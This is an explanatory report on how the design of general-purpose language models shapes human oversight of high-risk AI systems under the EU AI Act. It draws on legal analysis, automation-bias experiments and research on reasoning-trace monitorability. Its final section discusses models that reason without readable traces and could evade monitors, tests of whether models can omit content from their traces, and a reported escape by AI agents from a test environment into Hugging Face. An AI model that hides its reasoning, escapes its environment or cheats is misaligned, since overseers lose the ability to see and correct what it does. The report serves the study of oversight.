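# How the design of general-purpose AI models affects human oversight of high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act

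## What does the EU AI Act require of human oversight?

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions apply in stages. The Act bans a small number of practices, imposes few requirements on most uses of AI, and imposes the heaviest on "high-risk" systems, which include tools that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. One of these requirements is human oversight. Under Article 14, a company that puts a high-risk system on the market must have designed it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use.

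In its overview *AI Act*, the European Commission justifies the law partly by saying that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether, for example, a job applicant was unfairly disadvantaged. One remedy is to have a person monitor the system who can override its output. However, many high-risk systems now run on a model that a different company designed and trained, and before the system was built, that company had already determined much of what the person can see or stop.

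### A recruitment tool and the companies behind it

In a hypothetical case, a large AI developer trains a language model and sells access to it. A software company uses the model to build a tool that reads job applications, scores each one from 0 to 100 with a short explanation, and ranks the applicants. An employer buys the tool and uses it on 300 applications for a warehouse planner job. One of its recruiters opens the ranked list, reads some of the applications and decides whom to interview.

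The AI developer here is the model provider. The software company is the downstream provider, which the Act defines as the provider of an AI system that integrates a model, whether its own or another company's (definition listed by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur). The employer is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. The recruiter is the overseer, though the Act has no single word for this person and refers to the people "to whom human oversight is assigned".

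All of this depends on the distinction between a model and a system. Under the definition that *Recital 100* relies on, a general-purpose AI model shows significant generality, can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different systems. The European Commission's page on *Article 3* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A model becomes a system only when someone adds components, such as a user interface. In the example, the model takes in text and returns text. The system also includes the upload form, the standing instructions that the software company writes for the model, the code that sorts the scores, and the screen in front of the recruiter.

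### How a language model comes about

Developers first choose an architecture, the structure of the neural network. The network contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which turn text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The model writes by picking one token, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. The architecture determines how much text the model can take in at once and whether it can also handle images. It also means that each output comes directly from a very long calculation, with no separate record of reasons that a person could look up.

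The developers then pre-train the model, adjusting its parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token across a very large body of text. Most of the model's general knowledge comes from this stage, as do the associations it picks up from the text, such as those between certain names or schools and certain jobs.

After pre-training, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, developers train it on examples of good answers and then, very often, use reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, which are scored by human raters, a second model or an automatic check such as whether a program runs, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Post-training heavily influences how firmly the model words a guess, how readily it agrees with the user and when it refuses a request. It also heavily influences the reasoning trace,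 the text in which many current models work through a problem before they answer. The trace is itself generated text and may not faithfully reflect how the model reached its answer.

Finally, the model provider decides how to release the model. Some providers publish the weights for download. Others keep the weights and let customers' software send text to the model and receive text back over the internet. These providers also decide whether customers receive the full reasoning trace, a summary or nothing, whether customers can see the probabilities behind an answer, and how long each version stays available.

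When the software company starts work, the model's architecture, both stages of its training and most of its interface are already fixed. The company still chooses which model to buy, writes the instructions, and designs everything on the recruiter's screen. It may also train the model further on its own examples if the interface allows this.

The company could also build the tool as an agent, a model set up to carry out multi-step tasks using tools, with little human input between steps. Such a tool might look up applicants' public profiles, write to them and book interviews. The Act does not define agents. On its help pages for the Act, the European Commission says that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, because it usually has some form of interface, so the ordinary rules for general-purpose models and AI systems apply.

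### Which systems count as high-risk

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and a system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first is through Annex I, which lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. The second is through Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including recruitment and selection in the area of employment.

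In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* for comment. One of the worked examples is nearly the tool described above. It compares CVs with a job description and produces scores and rankings, which recruiters can review and override. The Commission classes the system as high-risk because the rankings are still a primary input to the decision.

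The reasoning applies well beyond recruitment. According to the Commission, the classification of an Annex III system depends only on whether its intended purpose includes a listed use. Human involvement does not change that purpose, so it does not change the classification. This must be correct if Article 14 is to have any effect, because companies could otherwise avoid its oversight requirement by promising minimal human review.

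Human involvement can indirectly affect whether a system counts as high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that do not materially influence decisions, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare an assessment. The part people play may help a provider show that its system does no more than that, but requiring human involvement is not enough by itself. A tool that only converted CVs into a common format, or put degrees into standard categories without weighing them, might qualify. The ranking tool would not, because it evaluates applicants and almost certainly performs profiling (automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person), which rules out the exemption. The software company could not gain the exemption by splitting the tool into a CV reader that looks harmless and a separate scorer, because the Commission would assess the combination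 as one system. The Commission treats agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose in the same way.

The draft could also cover a model provider that sells a general chat assistant under its own name. If the provider presents the assistant as suitable for everything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the marketing promoted them.

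These guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. They are also still a draft. The consultation closed in July, and the Commission had not adopted a final text by 20 November, according to the law-firm note in Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). None had appeared by the start of December.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

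The wording below is the current one, from the European Commission's page on *Article 14*, which includes all amendments up to 27 July 2026.

Under paragraph 1, the provider's basic duty is to design and develop the system, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Tests before release therefore do not meet this requirement on their own. Because the oversight must be effective, having a person somewhere in the process is not enough either.

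*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) separates two roles a person can have. A person is "in the loop" if the process cannot produce a decision without them, and "on the loop" if the process runs by default but they can step in to change or prevent the result. If no invitation goes out until a recruiter clicks "approve", she is in the loop, even if she clicks 300 times without reading a word. If the tool automatically rejects everyone who scores under 40 unless she objects, she is on the loop for those applicants. Baum and Laux argue that oversight in the legal sense belongs with the second, corrective role, and that the person must also be prepared and able to intervene. They want designers to treat one person holding both roles as a problem to solve.

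Baum and Laux also consider how the person forms a judgment. A recruiter who reads an application before seeing the tool's score can compare the score with her own view, but if she knows the applicant only through the tool's summary, her judgment depends on the system she is supposed to check. Their scheme is conceptual and expressly does not aim to interpret the Act's terms, but it fits the word "effectively" better than a count of human approvals would.

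Under paragraph 2, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data and accuracy. Oversight has to work both in normal use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". It is surely foreseeable that a busy recruiter might invite the top ten applicants and never open the other 290 applications.

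Paragraph 3 requires the measures to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. It allows two kinds of measure, separately or together. Under point (a), the provider builds measures into the system "when technically feasible". Under point (b), it identifies measures for the deployer to carry out. For example, the software company might build in a display of the passages that match each requirement in the job advertisement, and specify that the employer should have a recruiter read a random sample of low-ranked applications. In both cases, the provider must identify the measure before the system goes on the market.

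Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

(a) *Understand and monitor.* The overseer must be able to properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and watch for anomalies. For example, the recruiter would want to know that the scores are less reliable for CVs in Polish than in English. The software company can test for that, but it cannot easily find out what went into the model's training, which might explain the gap.

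(b) Overseers must be able to *remain aware of automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. This applies in particular to systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions, as a ranking tool does. The duty concerns awareness, and the next section examines the evidence on whether awareness makes people better at catching errors.

(c) *Interpret the output correctly*, with the help of any available interpretation tools. This can be difficult with a language model, because a score of 72 that looks like a measurement may only be a number the model wrote when instructed to give a score, with no defined scale.

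(d) *Decide not to use the system*, or disregard, override or reverse its output. Overriding a ranking tool seems easy, because the recruiter can invite the applicant in 140th place, but reversing its output is harder once the rejection letters have gone out.

(e) *Intervene or interrupt.* Overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar means that halts it in a safe state. This adds little for a tool that acts only when a user clicks, but a great deal for an agent halfway through writing to 300 applicants, where someone must have decided beforehand what a safe state would be.

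Paragraph 5 applies only to remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces on camera footage against a database. The deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. This is the only numerical requirement in Article 14. It does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the two-person check disproportionate. Remote biometric identification is especially likely to be useful in those areas, so the exemption could exclude many of its uses from the rule.

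### What the qualifiers do

In Article 14, the words "when technically feasible" appear only in paragraph 3(a), which covers measures that the provider builds into the system. If a measure cannot be built in, the provider can turn to measures that the deployer carries out. The qualifier does not extend to paragraph 1, so a provider could not use it to justify selling a system that nobody can effectively oversee.

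The Act does not define feasibility, and for systems that run on another company's model, much depends on whether it is judged against that model or against what other models allow. Suppose the software company picks a model whose interface returns no reasoning trace and no probabilities. The tool then cannot show the recruiter either of them, though this might have been possible with a competitor's model. If feasibility depends on the model the company chose, a poor choice lowers the standard. If it depends on what the available technology allows, the choice of model is part of the design that Article 14 regulates. The second reading fits paragraph 1 better, because picking the model is about the largest design decision the software company makes. No court has settled the question.

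The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" qualifies all five abilities in paragraph 4. Paragraph 3, which refers to risk, autonomy and context, is the natural guide to what is proportionate. On that basis, a plain "off" control could be enough for a simple ranking tool but not for an agent that contacts applicants. The cost of supporting an ability probably counts too, since proportionality in EU law usually involves weighing burdens against aims. But when people's livelihoods are at stake, it is hard to see how a provider could justify a tool whose scores the recruiter cannot question or set aside.

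There is still no detailed guidance on either phrase. The Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems. Harmonised standards, the European technical standards that companies can follow to be presumed compliant with the law, are also late. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament timeline last updated in October 2026, records two missed deadlines and only one published standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

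### Whose duty it is

The duty in Article 14 falls on the provider of the system. In the example, that is the software company, even though it did not train the model and cannot look inside it. The model provider does not take on this duty merely because its model is part of a high-risk tool, but it would if it marketed a high-risk system of its own.

This may be partly because of the law's history. The Commission's 2021 proposal already had an article on human oversight, written for AI systems. The Council and the Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models later, when they amended the proposal. That chapter gives model providers separate duties, mainly on documentation.

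### When the duty begins

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its recitals attribute the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The new dates are fixed and, as Legal 500 points out, do not depend on the standards being ready. The Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models has already applied to model providers since 2 August 2025.

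The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14, but it lets the Commission restrict specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 for products where an EU law listed in Section A of Annex I already gives equivalent or higher protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. Recruitment tools fall under Annex III, so these restrictions do not affect them.

Under a transitional rule, if the software company lawfully puts its ranking tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk requirements will apply to the tool only once the company significantly changes its design after that date. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Language models become outdated quickly, and when a provider withdraws an old version, its customers have to switch to a new one. The recital on the transitional rule does not address whether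 replacing the model in an otherwise unchanged tool counts as a significant design change. The argument that it does looks strong, because the model produces every score the recruiter sees.

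## How well do people catch an AI system's mistakes?

Article 14 works only if the person overseeing a high-risk system can notice when it goes wrong and respond. Researchers began studying this ability in aviation, long before language models. They have found that people accept a lot of wrong advice from machines and also reject a lot of sound advice, although some ways of presenting the advice lead to better results.

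### What an overseer needs

The Act does not define "effective" oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns et al., 2024) proposes a definition based on the view that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. Under this definition, an effective overseer must meet four conditions.

*Causal power* means that the person can change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues rule out "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. If the recruitment tool sends its rejection letters overnight and the recruiter sees the list the next morning, her override button is close to a pseudo-option.

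*Epistemic access* means understanding the situation well enough to recognise a risk and know which action would reduce it. The recruiter needs to know that the tool sometimes misreads unusual CV layouts, and that a low score for an experienced planner is a reason to open the application. She does not need perfect knowledge or an understanding of neural networks.

*Self-control* means that the person can decide on an action and carry it through. Exhaustion or boredom can take this ability away. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander.

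*Fitting intentions* means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk. If someone overseeing university admissions deliberately marks down applicants of colour, his oversight is worthless despite his power and knowledge. Conflicting roles are a more ordinary problem. The recruiter has to find the best candidates and also correct unfair rankings, which may mean inviting people who look weaker on paper. This is one reason to worry, as Baum and Laux do, about the same person making a decision and checking it.

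Sterz and colleagues adopt an account on which the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. So if the recruiter could not have known about an error or could not have changed it, the oversight was ineffective and blaming her would be unfair. People seem to sense this. In the drone-crash experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one.

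Sterz and colleagues treat the effectiveness of oversight as a matter of degree and don't specify how much a given use requires. Their conditions also describe what a person must have, and someone who meets them all can still miss most errors.

### Green's objection

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, doubts that people can oversee these algorithms effectively. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on governments' use of algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by an algorithm, some require that staff be free to depart from its output, and some demand "meaningful" oversight. He found that policymakers rarely cited evidence that these requirements work, and that most of the available research suggests they do not. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct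 three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States overruled their risk-assessment tools, but frequently to detain people whom the tool had recommended for release.

Green's larger point is that oversight rules can lead policymakers to approve tools they would otherwise have rejected, because they assume a person will catch the errors. When such a tool causes harm, frontline staff get the blame even though they had little control over the tool, while the officials who bought it and the company that sold it escape it. He thinks agencies should improve or stop using any algorithm that nobody would trust without frequent human corrections. He would also make them justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before they use it.

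Part of this criticism does not apply to the AI Act, because the provider must meet the requirements on data and accuracy whether or not anyone checks the output. But Article 14 does not expressly require the provider to test whether real recruiters notice the tool's errors, which is the evidence Green wants. He was also writing about public agencies and mostly about simple prediction tools, so newer experiments, including some with language models, are also relevant.

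### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

The experiment closest to the recruitment tool comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany act as applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a sum of money to return to a lender. The researchers then trained random forests to predict who would do well. These models combine many simple decision trees and are far more basic than language models. A "generic" version used gender and nationality among its inputs, and a "fair" version left them out.

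In summer 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each made 12 choices between two applicants. About a third decided alone, a third saw recommendations from the fair AI, and a third saw recommendations from the generic AI. Their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had performed. Those using the generic AI were told that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

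The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, but they followed neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by following the AI. This weak influence still changed the results. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI, this preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory AI, the professionals discriminated against women and Italian applicants.

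Gaudeul and colleagues therefore explicitly describe their participants as showing algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The professionals rejected much of the system's advice but still let its bias through, because they did not reject the biased part. This makes the rate of disagreement with a system a poor measure of oversight. An employer's logs showing that recruiters often overrule the tool are very weak evidence that they oversee it effectively.

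In follow-up interviews, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI system. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded in its summary of the study that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

The experiment was artificial, because participants saw only six characteristics per applicant, with plus and minus signs showing how the AI rated each, and no CV. A language model's fluent written explanation might persuade recruiters more, or a full application might give them more to check it against. There is little direct evidence either way. Kaya and Bogers (2026), one of whom works for the Danish job site Jobindex, say that few studies compare the fairness of human, AI and combined decisions in hiring.

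### Physicians with wrong advice

Most of the trials with language models have taken place in medicine, where researchers can write cases with known answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got error-free recommendations, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six cases.

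Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in each group consulted the recommendations, so the training had not discouraged them from doing so.

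No group in this trial worked without AI, so the gap is hard to interpret. The physicians with flawed recommendations received misleading advice in three cases, but they also missed the good advice that the others had. Some of the gap may reflect how difficult those cases were. Another simulated study, of 223 healthcare professionals, did include a baseline without AI advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that correct advice in that study made accurate decisions much more likely, while wrong advice lowered accuracy below the baseline, so wrong advice probably does harm in itself.

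The most striking figures come from a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls the clearest experimental estimate. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on the standard breast imaging scale, supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, so even they were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

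The 10 correct suggestions at the start are closer to ordinary use than they may seem. Sterz and colleagues point out that automation bias is especially likely when a system usually works, because it is then rational for people to focus on other things. A recruiter who has agreed with the tool 200 times has good reason to expect to agree with it again.

### When people did catch errors

Radiologists did better in a larger experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. In it, 101 radiologists in the United States each received 20 real cases. Some worked alone and others had advice from GPT-4, with its mistakes left in. The advice was a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

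When the model gave a single diagnosis and it was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong answer about 25% to 31% of the time. The figure was about 30% when the model showed step-by-step reasoning, but 63% to 80% when it gave a ranked list and the top answer was wrong. The same model produced all three formats, and only its instructions differed. The ranked list seems to have discouraged doubt, although a list of alternatives might be expected to encourage it. The model was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, and not always in the same ones, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

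Overall, radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, while the gains from the other two formats were small enough to be due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors, but their data support this only weakly, since radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. The model was also slightly more accurate when told to reason step by step. The reasoning no longer made a significant difference when the researchers looked only at cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format.

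*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a more direct way to help people catch errors. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average of judgments by three language models from different families. The physicians who saw this extra information scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the effect could be quite small. Because they saw both additions together, it is unclear which one helped.

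There is also some reassuring evidence from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assessment with those of physicians who did not. A classifier could barely tell the notes apart, and the study found no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. The physicians with the assessment did not appear to copy it. But they could also get information directly from the patient, as a recruiter could by reading the application first. The study also did not measure how many of the chatbot's errors they would have caught.

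### What the error rates mean for 1,000 applications

An overseer has to catch errors without overturning correct results. Suppose that a tool sorts 1,000 job applications into "invite" and "reject" and gets 80 of them wrong. A recruiter reviews all 1,000, corrects 60% of the errors and wrongly reverses 10% of the correct results. Her review fixes 48 errors but introduces 92, so the total rises from 80 to 124.

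She corrects 48 of the 80 errors and misses 32. She also makes 92 of the 920 correct results wrong. That leaves 124 wrong results, 44 more than if she had done nothing.

Now suppose the tool gives her better signals about which results to doubt, and she spots 80% of the errors and wrongly overturns 5% of the sound results. She corrects 64 errors, misses 16 and introduces 46 new ones, which leaves 62 wrong results, 18 fewer than without her review.

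More generally, if W results are wrong and S are sound, and the overseer overturns a share h of the wrong ones and a share f of the sound ones, the number of wrong results after her review is

W × (1 − h) + S × f

This is lower than W only if h ÷ f is greater than S ÷ W, which is 920 ÷ 80 = 11.5. A recruiter therefore has to be at least 11.5 times as likely to overturn a wrong result as a sound one to avoid adding errors. The first recruiter's ratio is 6 and the second's is 16. In the mammogram study, very experienced radiologists were right in 45.5% of the cases where the suggestion was wrong, and wrong in about 18% of those where it was right, a ratio of about 2.5. Rating mammograms is different from hiring, but the first recruiter's rates of 60% and 10% are not obviously pessimistic.

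Improving the model makes the break-even point harder to reach. If the tool got only 20 of the 1,000 wrong, the ratio would have to exceed 49, and the second recruiter, with her 80% and 5%, would increase the number of wrong results from 20 to 53. She would do more good by reviewing fewer applications. Now suppose the tool with 80 errors could flag 200 applications as doubtful, and 60 of the errors were among them. The first recruiter, reviewing only those 200 with her original 60% and 10%, would correct 36 and spoil 14. That would leave 58 wrong results, slightly fewer than the second recruiter left by reviewing everything, but nobody would look at the other 20 errors.

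The assumption that overturned results always flip is pessimistic. If a colleague gave a second reading whenever the recruiter had doubts, that would save many of the 92 spoiled results. The count also weights all errors equally. Inviting someone unsuitable wastes an hour of interviewing, while rejecting someone suitable may deprive that person of a job. Since Article 14 aims to reduce risks to people's rights, an employer could reasonably have recruiters check only the rejections and accept some extra interviews.

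### What depends on the model, the screen and the employer

The two percentages in the example depend on more than the recruiter. Sterz and colleagues divide the influences on oversight into the system's technical design, the individual overseer and the environment. When a company builds a tool on another company's model, each company determines part of the technical design.

The model determines how many errors occur and largely determines whether they look different from correct results. If it explains a guess as confidently as a clear case, the recruiter can't use the text to find the 80 errors among the 1,000. The model provider's interface also limits which signals the software company can pass on.

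The software company controls the screen and the instructions to the model, including the choice between a ranked list and a single diagnosis, to which the radiologists reacted very differently. The company can hide the score until the recruiter has formed her own view, which seems to reduce the influence of the machine's answer, although Sterz and colleagues note that people like such systems less. It can also avoid penalising disagreement. If the recruiter has to write a justification only when she overrules the tool, she may let a doubtful score stand because she has no good explanation ready. The company can also partly make up for a model that gives poor signals. The traffic light in the trial by Qazi and colleagues used other models' judgments, and a downstream provider could do the same without help from the main model's provider.

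The employer decides who checks the system's output and how much time they get. At three minutes per application, 1,000 applications take 50 hours, so a recruiter with one afternoon cannot check them all, however well the screen is designed. People defer more to outputs that are harder to verify independently, and a shortage of time makes every output harder to verify. The employer also decides whether recruiters can overrule the ranking without having to defend themselves to a manager, and controls their training, which seems to work better when people practise on examples of the system failing. Feedback matters too, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

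### Is awareness of the bias enough?

Article 14(4)(b) says that overseers must be enabled to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that, on its face, it requires providers to make awareness possible but doesn't require that people become less biased. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat it as a duty to notify, which a paragraph in the manual would satisfy.

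They argue for a stricter reading because Article 14 as a whole requires effective oversight. Under that reading, a provider must take measures that make the bias less likely and check whether those measures work. The experiments partly support this reading. The professionals using the generic AI had an explicit warning, and the physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training. Neither study had a comparison group without the warning or training, so awareness may still help, but it was clearly not enough.

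Article 14 also places the duty to address automation bias only on the system's provider, although the employer mostly controls the tiredness, workload and training that affect it. Laux and Ruschemeier would fill this gap through Article 26(2), which requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They think this plausibly includes making those people aware of automation bias.

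There is also a risk of overcorrection, because a software company that fears a fine for automation bias has a reason to nudge recruiters towards rejecting the tool's results. This harms the employer and the applicants, as with the 92 spoiled results above. The Act does not mention the opposite bias, algorithm aversion, which Gaudeul and colleagues observed in people doing this kind of work. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the lawmakers may have preferred human mistakes to a shift of power towards machines.

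The rule will be hard to enforce because awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad decision rarely proves that a bias caused it. In hiring, people may also disagree about which decisions were bad. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a provider that regards its tool as fair if the selection rate for any group is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the employer invites three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75% and the tool fails the test, but the employer could still judge the process fair because the difference is only one person. The overseer would also have to apply EU non-discrimination law, whatever threshold the provider had chosen.

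They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine, for example, the timestamps of decisions. Three hundred approvals in ten minutes would be hard to reconcile with careful review. Similarly, Bauer (2026) argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that regulators can see that an employer appointed and trained an overseer, but not whether that person could actually intervene.

Laux and Ruschemeier want harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research on automation bias. They suggest that the gold standard might be to test each oversight arrangement experimentally, but doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would require such costly tests for every high-risk system. Testing a tool that ranks job applicants need not be very expensive. The software company could plant wrong scores in a set of old applications, give them to a few dozen recruiters, and count how many wrong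 scores they correct and how many accurate ones they overturn.

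## Can an overseer follow how the model reached its output?

A recruiter who doubts a score of 31 for an applicant with long warehouse experience will want to know how the tool produced it. If the tool is built on a language model, the closest thing to a record of that process is the model's reasoning trace, provided the model writes one and the software company receives it. How much she can learn from the trace depends mostly on how the model provider built and trained the model. The traces of some of the most capable models became less informative during 2026.

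AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. (AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests new models, often before their release.) OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes in its trace that it is going to cheat, which makes it more monitorable than one that leaves this out. Faithfulness is a narrower property, the degree to which the trace reflects what produced the output. A largely unfaithful trace can still be useful if it mentions what the overseer needs to know.

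### Why the trace can be informative

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text in a stack of layers. Each layer does calculations on the results of the layer below. After the top layer, the model writes one token and starts again from the bottom, so it can do only a limited number of successive calculations before it writes something. The model can also look back at its internal results for earlier tokens, but this does not allow more successive steps, because each layer can use only results from the layers below it. If a problem needs more steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

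Suppose the warehouse job requires five years of experience, and an applicant has held three relevant jobs for 29, 11 and 38 months. The total is 78 months, or six and a half years. A model that cannot work this out in one pass has to write down the months and add them up. If it overlooks the last job, the trace will show a total of 40 months, and anyone who compares it with the CV can see that the job is missing.

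Traces have already helped investigators. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Ryan Greenblatt led an outside investigation for the nonprofit Redwood Research. He wrote that a lack of traces "would have greatly undermined our investigation", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’*

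*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, provides more systematic evidence. It proposes tests in which one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. In some tests, the researchers add a hint to the task and ask the monitor whether it changed the answer. In others, the monitor has to identify the steps the model took, or whether a program the model wrote cheats. The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of harmless cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. Monitors that could read the trace did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final answers, and longer traces generally made monitoring easier.

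### What makes traces shorter

In a model with recurrent depth, information from a later layer goes back to an earlier one, so the model uses some layers two or more times before it writes a token. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* explains that 100 layers used twice might reason nearly as well as 200 layers, while needing less memory and costing less to run. But this also lets the model do a longer chain of calculation between one word and the next, so it has less need to write down steps that an overseer could read.

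Stronger models also need fewer written steps, whatever their architecture. AISI measured this with mathematics problems that models had to answer without writing any working. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Earlier models had managed problems that would take about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of how hard the problems are for people, not how long the model ran. Understanding AI cites another test in which Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without a written trace were 8.6 times those of the next best model. If that model solved 20% of the tasks, Astra would solve about 68%.

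Reinforcement learning could affect traces in several ways. If a developer scores only the final answer, nothing in the training directly rewards a readable trace, but nothing rewards a misleading one either. If the developer scores the trace as well, the model may learn to write traces that look good. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally done this with some models, and concluded that it was unlikely to have done much harm. The reviewer in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* largely agreed, and wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had caused him. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for the trace.)

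Longer traces also cost more money, because generating each token takes computation. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that earlier OpenAI research found a fairly small model writing a long trace can sometimes match a stronger model writing a short one. The small model is easier to monitor but uses more computation. Providers serving millions of requests and software companies that pay by the token therefore have a commercial reason to prefer short traces.

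### Control over the trace

Researchers also measure whether a model can change its trace on request. The CoT-Control tests give a model a question and an instruction about its reasoning, such as to avoid the word "chromosome" while reasoning about a genetics question. High control is bad for oversight because it suggests the model could also leave out something the overseer needs to see.

The first results on whether models can control their reasoning traces were reassuring. The Decoder reports that success rates across more than 13 models ranged from 0.1% to 36.1%, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking at 0.2%. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that this control increased somewhat with model size but fell quickly with more post-training and longer reasoning. Reinforcement learning seemed, if anything, to protect the trace from such control.

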